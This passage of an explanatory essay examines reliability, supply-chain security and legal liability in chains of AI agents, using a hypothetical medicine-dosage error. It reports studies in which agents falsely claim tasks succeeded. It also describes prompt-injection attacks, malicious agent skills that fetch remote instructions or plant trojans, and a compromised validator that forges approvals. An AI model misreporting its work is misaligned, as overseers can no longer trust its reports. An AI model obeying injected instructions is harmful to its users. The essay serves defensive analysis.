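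However, a final check needs access to good evidence. In the same experiments, the arrangement of agents that Zhou and colleagues call flat completed 53.0 per cent of tasks despite the faults, and the other two completed about 3 per cent. The flat arrangement did better mainly when the later agents could get the missing evidence by another route. Switching to it rescued between 19.3 and 27.0 per cent of failed runs, while switching to a different language model rescued at most 4.5 per cent. No method of recovering evidence worked when the same fault reached every route, and an agent that checks another agent's answer by asking it again has only one route.

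The end-to-end argument about confirmations matters more now because agents decide what to do next from what their tools return. In *RECEIPT*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested commands that normally ask the user a question before acting. When no terminal is attached, most of the agent software they studied closes the input channel, so the commands can't receive an answer. Under that condition, 18 of 156 commands returned the success code without doing what the user requested, including one for clearing unused data that removed nothing. Another 12 went ahead without the confirmation they normally ask for.

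Yang and colleagues chose commands that prompt for input, so this failure rate does not represent commands in general. They recommend that a tool report both what it did and how the call ended. When they told agents what each program was waiting for, false claims of success fell from 34 to 9 across five models.

Agents also claim success when the failure is visible to them. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) tested what six models report after a tool fails. Without special instructions, they falsely claimed success in 22.8 per cent of their responses. A plain instruction to be transparent reduced this to 9.3 per cent, and stricter rules about evidence reduced it to 0.8 per cent.

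*RUIBench* (2026), a test of agents that control robots, shows why feedback on each step is not enough. The coding agent Claude Code claimed to have finished the task in 82.1 per cent of its failed attempts, and Codex did so in 70.9 per cent. Telling the agents when an action had failed reduced these false claims only slightly. Automatic retries reduced them further, but did not make more tasks succeed. A fresh model that saw only the final images the agents had already received recognised 70.2 per cent of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9 per cent of Codex's. The test has only 30 tasks, but it supports checking the final result against the original goal.

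*Agent Transfer Protocol* (Qiu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that separates the two kinds of confirmation. Each organisation runs a server for its agents' messages, much as it would for email. The receiving server confirms that it has checked and stored a message, and is responsible for keeping the message from then on. The agent reports the result of the work in a separate message. In the dosage example, a confirmation from Y's server would prove that A's question had arrived safely, but it would contain no information about the dose.

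### Meaning has no checksum

The file transfer is easier to check than most agents' work because the right result is an exact copy. An agent is usually meant to change what it receives. B's summary should differ from C's output, and no simple calculation can distinguish a harmless change of wording from a dangerous change of unit.

*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest equivalent to a checksum for meaning. In its system, one agent reads the user's request and turns each requirement into an exact quotation and a condition that a program can test. A digital signature protects this list from changes in transit. Other agents do the work, and the program tests the final decision against every condition. On the same runs with Qwen3-8B, a small language model, the program caught 78.7 per cent of decisions that broke a requirement, compared with 59.0 per cent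 for a language model acting as checker.

When Chen and colleagues supplied a perfect list of requirements, no unsafe decisions got through. The remaining risk therefore came from turning the request into that list. Adding one malicious line of text before that step raised the share of unsafe decisions from 14.6 to 37.5 per cent with Qwen3-8B and from 16.7 to 97.2 per cent with gemma-4-12b. Extra tests on the list blocked these attacks, but also blocked 45.8 per cent of harmless requests with Qwen3-8B and 22.2 per cent with gemma-4-12b.

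These tasks were artificial, and all their requirements were numerical. A medicine dose is also numerical, so a partial checksum is realistic for the dosage example. Writing one for a legal summary or a piece of advice would be much harder.

A final check can also compare the result with the wrong thing. In 2013, a University of California, San Francisco hospital gave a patient 39 antibiotic pills when the correct dose was one (UCSF, 2015). According to WGBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), the nurse thought the dose seemed like a lot and considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. She scanned the barcode on the first pill, and the system confirmed that the 16-year-old should take all 39. He had a seizure hours later.

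The check took place at the bedside, just before the harm. But bedside scanning links the drug to the medication order, as the American patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet explains. The order was for 39 pills, so the scan matched. Comparing the order with a normal dose for the patient would have been more useful here.

### An injury cannot be retried

The file transfer program can check the file after writing it, because a bad copy does no harm if the program replaces it. But many agent actions, including the overdose, are irreversible, which *Revisable by Design* (2026) defines as impossible to compensate for, or possible only at a prohibitive cost.

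Retrying also works best for temporary faults. If C's software always writes "ml" where it should write "mg", A can run the whole chain ten times and get "5 ml" every time. A needs to use another source or stop and involve a person.

A retry can even cause new harm. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) studies tools that complete an action but return an error or no answer. An agent that tries again may repeat the action, so the paper recommends first checking whether the intended result already exists. In the version where A reorders the medicine, a lost reply from the pharmacy could lead A to place a second order. Repeated requests are an old problem, and the network between A and the pharmacy can't solve it.

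### Which party is the end?

In the dosage example, the end could be A, the last agent in the chain. It could also be the home-care firm, which put A to work and knows what its carers do. The carer who acts on the answer and the patient who takes the medicine are candidates too. Clark and Blumenthal expected this kind of dispute and wrote that "sometimes one actor's end is another actor's middle". Z considers the job done when B receives an answer, while the firm considers it done when the patient has had the right dose.

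If the carer is the end, the most important check falls to someone who cannot see how the answer was produced and has to use the assistant her employer chose. Clark and Blumenthal note that most users lack the skills to verify what a program is doing. A better reading is that the firm is the party whose trust matters. It has extended that trust to A but not to B or C, because nobody at the firm chose them. Clark and Blumenthal also describe a 2000s review by the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the design of internet standards. The board accepted services in the middle only if one of the ends had explicitly put them there. By that standard, A should treat whatever B returns as unchecked.

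However, A may not be trustworthy for every function. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places text in material an agent reads so that the agent takes it for an instruction. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent vulnerable to such manipulation cannot reliably stop itself from leaking data, and that limits on its outgoing connections therefore belong in the network. A separate program beside each agent would intercept every message and tool call, and allow, alter or block it under rules that the agent cannot change.

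Tran and colleagues present this as an application of the end-to-end argument, though it may look like the opposite. A function belongs at the endpoint if the endpoint can perform it completely, and here the endpoint can't. Their reasoning is close to what Moors wrote about congestion. The program would also belong to the organisation that runs the agent, so in Clark and Blumenthal's terms the function moves to a place the organisation can trust.

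The case is convincing for fixed rules, such as a list of permitted destinations. It is weaker for judgements about content, because Tran and colleagues accept that an attacker could mislead the separate program by manipulating the context the agent gives it. They also expect incoming messages to be much harder to control, since the sender may hide or fake the information needed to judge them. The wrong dose, "5 ml", is an incoming message. The separate program could stop A from contacting an unapproved records agent, but the dose could still get through if the firm had approved B.

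### Where the dose check goes

Suppose every connection in the dosage example is perfect, so C's "5 ml" reaches B unchanged and B's summary reaches A unchanged. The patient still gets twenty times the correct dose, because the errors happened inside C and B, just as the bytes at MIT changed places inside the gateway.

The decisive check belongs in A, before the carer sees the answer. A simple comparison with the drug's normal range would be enough to stop this dose. A should get the strength of the liquid from the label on the bottle and the normal range from a drug reference, so that neither figure comes through B or C. X can build this check, and the firm can refuse to use A without it. A could also show the carer the dose in milligrams as well as millilitres, which would give her a better chance of noticing a mistake A missed.

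In the reordering version, a useful confirmation from the pharmacy would include the quantity it is about to supply. A might then notice an order for twenty times the usual amount in time to cancel it. If the pharmacy replied only "Order received", A would know just that the message had arrived.

The end-to-end argument concerns where to put a function in a system and does not by itself determine who is to blame. The fact that the final check belonged in A does not excuse Z, whose tool produced the wrong unit. Nor does the argument prove that X was careless or owes the patient money, which depends on X's legal duties and on what a careful developer would have done. In the MIT case, the argument shows that the programmers needed a final check, but not whether they or the gateway's operators should have paid to repair the files.

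Z and Y still have good reason to check their own work, even if A catches every dangerous dose. If C often gets the unit wrong, A will often stop and leave carers waiting for a pharmacist. A's check also may not show X where the error came from, because "5 ml" looks the same whether C returned the wrong unit or B added it to a bare number.

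## Supply-chain security: proof of origin and limited permissions

To trace the wrong unit to C or B, X would need a record of where the figure came from and what each agent did to it. This record is called provenance, and software companies already keep it for programs. A program often contains hundreds of parts that its developer downloaded and never read, many of them written by strangers. An attacker who alters one popular part can reach every product that uses it.

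### Records of origin

Suppose X builds A with a small free library, written by a stranger, that converts units.

X first needs to know that the library is in its product. A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a program and their versions. X produces the list, usually with an automatic tool. If someone finds a flaw in version 2.3 of the library, X or its customers can search their lists to see which products contain that version. The list does not show whether a component is safe, so somebody has to keep checking it against databases of known flaws.

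X also needs to know that it has the real library, which it can check with a digital signature. The stranger calculates the file's fingerprint, a stronger kind of checksum, and signs it with a secret key. X recalculates the fingerprint and uses the matching public key to check the signature. A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key signed this exact file. X still has to make sure that the key belongs to the right person and that nobody has stolen a copy.

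A signature on a finished file doesn't show how the file was made. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a build process turns it into a file that a computer can run. An attacker who gets into the build process can add something that appears nowhere in the source code. Build provenance records which source code went in, what process ran and who ran it. The Build track of Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a public specification, grades builds on four levels by how hard this record is to fake.

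| Level | Record of the build | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | None |
| L1 | A record exists, possibly unsigned | Against honest mistakes, but anyone can forge the record |
| L2 | A hosted build service generates and signs the record | Against changes made after the build |
| L3 | The service also keeps builds apart and keeps the signing key away from the developer's own build steps | Against changes made during the build |

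From L2 upwards, the library's author would have to attack the build service to fake the record, although this may still be easy at L2. X has to check that the record is authentic and that it names the source code X expected. Version 1.2 of the SLSA specification adds a separate track for changes to the source code.

Another open framework, in-toto, covers a whole sequence of steps. The owner of a project signs a plan that lists each step, such as writing, testing and packaging, and who may carry it out. Each person or machine then signs a statement, called an attestation, of the files it received and produced. X can check that the right party performed every step and that the files leaving one step match those entering the next. This would reveal whether someone swapped a file between testing and packaging, but not whether the tests were adequate.

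X can also pin the library, which means its build instructions name one exact version and that version's fingerprint. The build stops if the downloaded file doesn't match. Pinning blocks malicious updates but also urgent security fixes, so somebody at X has to review new versions and update the pinned version.

Now suppose the stranger made an ordinary mistake, and the library labels milligrams as millilitres. X's bill of materials lists the library correctly, the signature is valid, an L3 record shows that the official source code produced the file, and the pin ensures that X always gets the same faulty version. Every check passes because the checks cover who made the library and whether anyone altered it, but not whether it is correct.

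### A backdoor with a valid signature

Checks of origin also fail when the person with the valid key is the attacker. XZ Utils is a free set of compression programs that most versions of Linux include. One unpaid maintainer had looked after it for years when, in 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan began to send useful fixes and gradually earned the right to publish releases. In early 2024, two releases with Jia Tan's valid signature contained a hidden backdoor that could have given an attacker control of many internet servers.

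Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor in March 2024 because logins on a test machine took about half a second too long. By then the releases containing it had reached mainly test and early-access versions of Linux.

Build provenance might have helped a little. Part of the backdoor was in the published releases but not in the public source code, and a build record tied to that source code could have exposed the difference. But Jia Tan could also change the source code, and could have put the whole backdoor there and hoped that nobody read it closely.

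### Tools and skills from strangers

Agents depend on ordinary software components and on some written mostly in plain English. One of these is the skill, a text file of instructions for a particular kind of task, sometimes with programs attached. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) explains that people download skills from public registries and their agents then follow the instructions with the user's permissions. MCP servers, which connect agents to tools, often come from equally open places.

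In June 2026 the security firm AIR showed how little vetting a skill can prove. It published a harmless skill that told agents to fetch further instructions from a web address. According to *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026), the skill passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA. AIR then changed what was at the address. By AIR's own count, the skill reached 26,000 agents. AIR sells security products, so that number deserves some caution, but Hoppe found the submission, the review and the file on GitHub.

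A signature or a pinned version would not have protected the agent in AIR's test, because the skill's file could stay the same while the linked page changed. Protection would have required a reviewer to reject the link or the agent's software to refuse instructions from outside the reviewed file.

Tool descriptions have a similar weakness. An MCP server sends the agent a description of each tool, which the model reads to decide when and how to use the tool. After the user approves a tool, the server can send a different description with new instructions. The agent's software can keep a fingerprint of the approved description and ask the user to approve it again if it changes. But if the tool runs on its operator's computers, as C does, the operator can change the program behind the description at any time, and the user has no file to pin.

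Pinning works better against the attacks reported in TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* (August 2026). The research group Zenity Labs found that attackers had cloned skills and later added code to steal passwords and other credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, though the number of victims may be much smaller because one person can download a skill many times. A user who had pinned the earlier, harmless version would not have received the malicious code.

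AIR also found a real campaign, which ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes. Since July 2026 an attacker had been publishing "improved" copies of popular skills for coding agents. Each copy contained the genuine updater for Notepad++, a text editor, with a valid signature that covered only the updater. When the updater ran, it loaded a malicious file that the attacker had placed beside it, and that file installed a trojan.

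On 26 November AIR counted 487 public repositories that still held the malicious files. Of these, 413 were copies of other repositories, and 20 belonged to real developers; the attacker had used a stolen access token to alter their projects. The registry skills.sh still listed one of the skills, with three independent security audits all marked PASS.

The auditors were probably in the best position to notice, since examining the skill was their job. The registry could also have asked why a near-copy of a popular skill came with a Windows program. An individual developer had much less chance of noticing, and three passes would have reassured most people. Yet those harmed were the people who installed the skills and the developers whose projects the attacker altered. An auditor that misses a trojan may lose some reputation, but it has little money at stake unless a contract or a court makes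 it pay.

Wibowo and Polyzos count the registration of agents and the vetting of tools among the four foundations of a safe open network of agents. Vetting a tool only once, at publication, is too weak. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), part of an analysis of 35,878 skills, also reports that some malicious skills hide their instructions from reviewers. Checks during use can come too late as well. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes fake tools for cryptocurrency exchanges that started their malware before the agent's first tool call, so a program that inspects tool calls could not have stopped the malware from starting.

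### The confused deputy

An attacker can sometimes get a trustworthy program to misuse its rights, without having to replace it. The computer scientist Norm Hardy described this in 1988 as the confused deputy problem. His example was a compiler, the program that performs a build, on a computer shared by many customers. The compiler had the right to write to a system folder, where it kept statistics about its use. The same folder held the company's billing records. A customer with no right to change those records asked the compiler to save some output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the file. The system didn't limit the compiler's right to write in the folder to the purpose for which it had been granted.

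Agents are especially prone to this because they receive instructions and data as the same kind of text. If an agent can send email and reads a document containing a prompt injection, it may send messages that the document's author had no right to send.

The usual remedy is least privilege, giving each program only the rights its task needs. In a delegation chain, an agent should pass on fewer rights than it holds. Suppose the home-care firm lets A see the medication records of all its patients and order medicine for them. When A asks B about one evening dose, A can attach a signed token that lets B read one patient's medication list for five minutes. B can give C a narrower token, but cannot add rights. An attacker who has taken control of B can use B's token to read that one list, but not to order medicine.

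In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested limits of this kind on a chain of four agents. A supervisor passed on each task, a researcher gathered information, a validator approved or refused the action, and an executor carried it out on a store of emails. Of the 60 tasks, 24 were unsafe. When Safin and colleagues replaced the validator with a compromised version that forged approvals, the executor carried out every unsafe action. They then required a signed, single-use token tied to the task and made the executor check a separate list of permitted actions. The executor then carried out no unsafe actions, even though the validator was still compromised.

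Safin and colleagues also tested the two protections separately against an attacker who had the signing key. The list alone stopped every unsafe action, but the token alone stopped none because the attacker could sign valid tokens. They conclude that "a signature authorizes provenance, not permission". The list's perfect score is less impressive because the same group wrote the tasks and the list. It shows that the executor obeyed the list, but a company may find it much harder to write a good list for less predictable work.

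In a gentler attack, Safin and colleagues put a fake approval into a document that the researcher retrieved. This never led to an unsafe action, even with no token or list, but it caused the validator to block 49.1 per cent of legitimate tasks. Adding an agent that removed such claims before the validator saw them cut this to 7.4 per cent. The validator then also approved 4.2 per cent of the unsafe tasks, but the executor's checks stopped all of them. Limits on permissions can therefore make it safer to use a less strict validator.

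### Duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

Most companies can choose whether to use these techniques. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) turns some of them into legal duties for manufacturers that sell software or connected devices in the EU. Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027.

Under Article 13(5), manufacturers must "exercise due diligence when integrating components sourced from third parties", so that the components do not compromise the product's security. This duty also covers free components. How much checking is needed depends on the risk. The Act's introductory text suggests looking for the CE marking, which indicates that a product meets EU rules. It also suggests checking that a component gets regular security updates, searching public databases for known vulnerabilities, or running extra security tests. Manufacturers must also draw up a bill of materials,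 but they do not have to publish it.

The suggested checks are much better at finding neglected components than hostile ones. Most of them would have missed the XZ backdoor, because the project had recent updates and no database listed a vulnerability in the new releases. Only extra tests could have found the problem, and Freund found it because he happened to be measuring something else.

Article 13(6) requires a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component to tell whoever makes or maintains the component and to fix the problem in its own product. If the manufacturer has written a fix, it must share that too. This sends information back up the supply chain, from the companies that use a component to its maker.

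Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives the deadlines. An early warning is due within 24 hours of the manufacturer becoming aware of the problem, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, and the final report on an incident is due a month after the fuller notification. The manufacturer reports once, through a single online platform, and the information goes to ENISA and the national response teams concerned.

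The Act also requires the manufacturer to inform affected users, and provides that a report does not by itself increase anyone's liability. Without that protection, a company might keep quiet for fear of creating evidence against itself.

These rules don't fit the fake skills well. An incident counts as severe if it can lead to malicious code running on a user's system, as the trojan did. But the product's manufacturer has to report it, and here the skill's publisher was the attacker. The registry may have no duty either, because merely hosting software in an open repository does not count as putting it on the market.

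### Unpaid maintainers

Open-source developers objected to early drafts of the Act. Commercial products depend on free components, such as XZ Utils, that volunteers maintain in their spare time. A volunteer can't run a compliance department or promise a report within 24 hours, and may stop publishing code if the law requires such things.

The final text places most of the burden on companies that use the code commercially. A person who publishes free software without making money from it does not have a manufacturer's duties, and neither does someone who only contributes code to another person's project. Under guidance that the European Commission adopted in July 2026, a donation link does not turn a project into a business, even if donations exceed its costs, unless the donations are in effect a price for access (Orrick, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). The guidance is not binding, but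 the Center for Cybersecurity Policy expects it to influence how national authorities enforce the Act.

The Act places lighter duties on "open-source software stewards", the foundations and companies that give free software projects sustained support. They must have a written security policy and cooperate with the authorities. They must report actively exploited vulnerabilities only to the extent that they are involved in development, and they face no fines.

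This answers the legal objection fairly well, but the practical problem remains. If a thousand manufacturers examine the same free library, its maintainer may receive a thousand questions without being paid to answer them. The duty to share fixes should help, because some manufacturers will send a fix with their message. The Act also lets the Commission set up voluntary attestation programmes, in which a manufacturer or public body could pay for a security assessment of a free component. One good assessment could serve everyone who uses the component, but this gives each manufacturer a reason to wait for another to pay for it.

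### Signing the wrong dose

In the dosage example, X could build A to refuse any dose that arrives without a source, so A would reject B's summary. Y would then have a reason to keep sources attached. If Z signed each of C's answers and B forwarded the signed original with its summary, A could verify that "5 ml" came from C and that nobody had changed it on the way, but the dose would still be wrong.

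Provenance is more useful in the variant where C returns only the number 5 and B adds "ml". C's signed original has no unit, so A can detect that the unit came from B and stop. Even when a signed record can't prevent the harm, it makes the source of the error easier to find afterwards, as interaction logs do. Companies along a chain of contracts could require such records from one another.

Limited permissions would not prevent the overdose, because B and C only read data and answer a question, as they should. But such limits work very well when A reorders the medicine. If A may order no more than the patient's usual monthly supply, an order for twenty times as much fails whatever figure A has received. This protection doesn't depend on anyone noticing the wrong unit or trusting Y or Z.

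The Cyber Resilience Act would probably do little for the injured patient. A may count as a product if carers install it on their phones, but B and C run on their owners' servers, and Orrick reports that software users can only reach remotely usually falls outside the Act. A remote service is covered if the product needs it to work and the manufacturer developed it or had it developed, but X did not develop B or C or have them developed. The duty to check components also applies to those a manufacturer integrates during design and development, and A chose B after that, while the carer was waiting. X would still have to assess the security risks of A's foreseeable use, which includes contacting agents that nobody at X has examined.

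An assistant that advises on doses may also be a medical device, and the Act excludes medical devices, which fall under separate rules with their own security requirements. Even if the Act covered all three companies, it concerns security, and nobody attacked C. C's wrong unit is an ordinary error that any user could trigger with a routine question. The patient would have to seek compensation under other law, including the EU's new Product Liability Directive.

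## Product liability for components and finished products

Product liability law makes companies responsible for harm their products cause. Manufacturers have long built products from other companies' parts, so courts already have rules about who is responsible for a defective part. Much of the American law goes back to *MacPherson v. Buick*, which New York's highest court decided in 1916.

Donald MacPherson bought a new Buick from a dealer. While he was driving it, the wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled, and the car collapsed and threw him out. Buick had bought the wheel from another manufacturer. There was evidence that a reasonable inspection would have revealed the bad wood, and that Buick had not made one.

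Buick argued that it owed MacPherson nothing because it had sold the car to the dealer. At the time, a manufacturer generally owed a duty of care only to its direct buyer, except for especially dangerous products such as poisons. Judge Benjamin Cardozo widened the exception to any product that is reasonably certain to endanger people if its maker is careless, provided the maker also knows that people other than the buyer will use it without testing it again. A car met both conditions, as does an assistant that tells carers how much painkiller to give.

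The wheel maker's good reputation did not excuse Buick either. Cardozo wrote that Buick "was responsible for the finished product" and had to put the parts through "ordinary and simple tests". The dissenting judge pointed out that the same supplier had delivered 80,000 wheels without a known case of bad wood. But a test that takes little effort can be worth doing even when failures are that rare, as A's arithmetic check on doses would be. Cardozo also thought the need for caution grows with the likelihood of danger.

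MacPherson had to show that Buick had been careless. American courts later dropped this requirement for many claims about defective products. In *Vandermark v. Ford* (1964), a case about a new car with faulty brakes, California's Supreme Court held that a manufacturer cannot escape strict liability by tracing the defect to a part that somebody else supplied.

### When the maker of a part is liable

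Cardozo left open whether MacPherson could also have sued the wheel maker. The usual modern answer is in section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. A Restatement is not itself law, but courts often follow it. Under section 5, the supplier of a part is liable in two situations:

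- The part itself is defective, and the defect causes the harm.
- The supplier took a substantial part in integrating its part into the design of the product, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

Outside these situations, the supplier of a non-defective part is not liable for what the assembler does with it. Otherwise, a company that sells the same valve to hundreds of manufacturers would have to become an expert in all of their products. The Restatement's commentary adds that making a part to the buyer's specification, or giving technical advice about it, does not by itself count as substantial participation.

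The second situation matters in the variant of the dosage example where C correctly returns 5 without a unit and B adds "ml". C works as documented, so Z is probably not liable for a defective part. But if Z's engineers had helped Y design how B reads C's answers, Z could be liable for the combination.

A supplier may also argue that the buyer was expert enough to know the danger. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), California's Supreme Court held that a manufacturer did not have to warn a trained air-conditioning technician about a hazard that people in the trade should know. The defence is harder to use when the person at risk is someone other than the expert buyer. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), a broker supplied asbestos to an experienced asbestos company and argued that the company already knew the danger. The same court required the broker to show that it had actually and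 reasonably relied on the company to warn the people who would use the material, and the broker lost.

Z might argue that Y builds medical software and should have read that C reports doses in milligrams. But B may have found C by itself, and perhaps nobody at Y read the documentation. Z would struggle to show that it relied on Y when it did not know Y was a customer. The defence also concerns warnings, so it would barely help Z in the main version of the example, where C returns the wrong unit.

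### Is software a product in American law?

Strict product liability applies only to products, and American courts disagree on when software is one. State law mostly governs the question. The Restatement's rules cover tangible goods, as well as other things whose distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible goods.

Courts have usually refused to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after they relied on a reference book to pick wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which earlier courts had treated as products because a pilot uses a chart as a tool, much like a compass. The court suggested that software that fails to work as designed might also be a product.

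In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), an early case on algorithms, another federal appeals court ruled against the claimant. It held that a tool for estimating the risk of releasing a defendant before trial was not a product under New Jersey law. The tool offered information and recommendations, and nobody distributed it commercially.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) went further towards treating AI as a product. A mother sued over a chatbot app after her teenage son's suicide, and a federal trial judge in Florida let her product liability claims go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned the ideas expressed in the chatbot's messages. The judge also allowed a claim against Google as a component maker, because the mother alleged that Google had played a substantial part in building its language models into the app.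 At that stage the judge had to assume that her allegations were true. The companies later agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

The distinction between design and content is hard to apply to the dosage example. "Evening dose: 5 ml" is content, but building A without a dose check is a design decision. The patient's lawyer would focus on the missing check and compare A to an aeronautical chart, because the carer uses its answer to measure out a drug.

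### Software under the European Directive

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), "product" includes software. Courts use the directive's recitals to help interpret its articles. According to the recitals in the final text before publication, the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), software is a product whether it sits on a phone or runs on the maker's servers, and anyone who provides an AI system is treated as a manufacturer. B and C can therefore be products even though nobody at the home-care firm has installed them.

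However, the recitals exclude information, including the contents of an e-book. The Court of Justice of the European Union treated information the same way under the old law in the *Krone* case (2021). An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to treat rheumatic pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the correct time was two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction, and the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

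That is almost the same mistake as "ml" for "mg". If C's code attaches the wrong unit, Z has a defective program. If the code works but an employee typed the wrong unit into C's database, Z could argue that only the information was wrong. This argument looks weak, because the recitals count a continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as a "related service", meaning a digital service that a product needs for one of its functions. A related service counts as a component if the product's manufacturer controls its integration. Supplying dose data to a medication assistant looks much more like supplying traffic data than like publishing a newspaper column.

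Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The standard is what the public at large can expect, not what the victim expected. Courts must also consider foreseeable use of the product and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. A warning does not make an unsafe product safe, so X could not make A safe by adding "please confirm all doses with a pharmacist" to every answer, especially since, under the recitals, a manufacturer should foresee misuse caused by an ordinary lapse of concentration.

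Article 8 makes the manufacturer of the finished product liable for defects in the product and in components integrated or connected within its control. The maker of the defective component is liable too. That maker could be the developer of the language model inside A, if a defect in the model made A defective. The home-care firm becomes a manufacturer if it puts its own name on A and presents itself as the maker.

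If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the victim can also claim against its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. If neither exists, a company that stores and ships the product may be liable. These rules suit physical goods better than a lookup tool that another agent found online, because the tool may have no importer and no company that stores or ships it.

The Directive does not cover free software unless somebody develops or supplies it commercially. If X builds the volunteer's faulty unit-conversion library into A, X is liable for the fault, not the volunteer.

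### How the patient proves the case

Without help, a patient who has never heard of Y or Z would find it nearly impossible to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link.

Under Article 9, a claimant who has shown that the claim is plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate. It can also protect trade secrets and require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form. Under the recitals, this evidence includes documents that the defendant has to compile for the purpose, but national laws may differ on this. According to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025), Denmark's draft law expressly allowed courts to order newly compiled documents, while Finland's only let courts decide how a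 party presents existing evidence.

Article 9 applies only between the parties to the case. A patient who sues X alone can get X's records, but must rely on other national rules to get records from Y and Z. Suing all three companies would solve this, once the patient knows who they are. The three-year limit for suing starts only when the patient knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the identity of the liable company, but there is also a general limit of ten years from the product's release.

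Article 10 reduces what the patient has to prove. Courts must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as required, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A dosing assistant that tells a carer to give twenty times the correct dose seems comparable. Once the patient has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind the defect typically causes.

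In complicated cases, the court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant faces excessive difficulty proving them, even after disclosure, and shows that they are likely. Under the recitals, a claimant need not explain how an AI system works to show that proof is too difficult. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

These rules help the patient most in a claim against X, where it may be enough to show that A was probably defective and probably caused the overdose, without finding out whether the error began in C or in B. They help less in showing that C was the source.

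The meaning of "excessive" difficulty is already in dispute. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make the presumption easier to use, although the Directive generally forbids states from adopting stricter or more lenient rules than its own. A business group has asked the European Commission for guidance on the presumptions, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*.

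### Defences, other people's mistakes and recourse

A manufacturer is not liable if it can show that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. This defence protects a carmaker against faults that somebody else introduces later, but it gives much less protection for software, because Article 11 removes it when the defect comes from software, an update or a related service within the manufacturer's control. A missing security update can also make the manufacturer liable.

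X might try the "development risk" defence, which applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available. It would almost certainly fail here, since confusion between milligrams and millilitres is a well-known hazard. X could more plausibly argue that nobody can predict everything a language model will do. But the recitals provide that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. States may also exclude the defence, as Finland's draft does.

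In Europe, a component maker is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer. In the United States, section 5 of the Restatement leads to much the same result when a sound component ends up in a badly designed product, but there the victim has to prove that the component maker took a substantial part in the integration.

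Under Article 13, a third party's mistakes do not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. If a carer should have questioned the teaspoon of painkiller but did not, X still owes the patient the whole sum. The same applies if a defect in A let an attacker plant the wrong dose through a prompt injection. A court may reduce the award only if the patient, or someone for whom the patient is responsible, was at fault, and the patient would not normally be responsible for a carer sent by a firm.

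If X, Y and Z are all liable for the overdose, Article 12 makes them jointly and severally liable. Under Article 14, the company that pays the victim has a right of recourse against the others, and national law sets the details. A contract cannot limit a manufacturer's liability to the victim.

A manufacturer can, however, agree by contract not to seek recourse from a company whose software it builds into its product. This is allowed only if the software company was a small or micro enterprise when its component reached the market, which in EU law means fewer than 50 staff and a low turnover or balance sheet. If Z is such a company and X has signed a waiver, X bears Z's share of the loss as well as its own, as it might if Z were bankrupt, but the patient's claim does not change.

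This protection helps only suppliers that negotiate a waiver. Z has no contract with X, so it has no waiver, and X could claim Z's whole share from it. Freeman and colleagues note that the German and Slovak drafts left out the rule on small software makers. The German government thought the rule unnecessary because companies could already agree to such waivers under ordinary contract law.

### Which losses and products the Directive covers

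Only natural persons can claim. The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to property, but not damage to the defective product itself or to property used only for work. It also covers the destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use professionally. A manufacturer could therefore be liable if its agent deletes someone's family photographs, but not if the agent ruins a company's accounts. It would not be liable for the loss of the photographs if the owner could restore them from a backup at no cost.

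Financial losses are covered if they result from one of these kinds of damage. The injured patient can claim medical costs and lost wages, as well as compensation for pain and suffering if national law allows it. Pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not result from such damage, is not covered.

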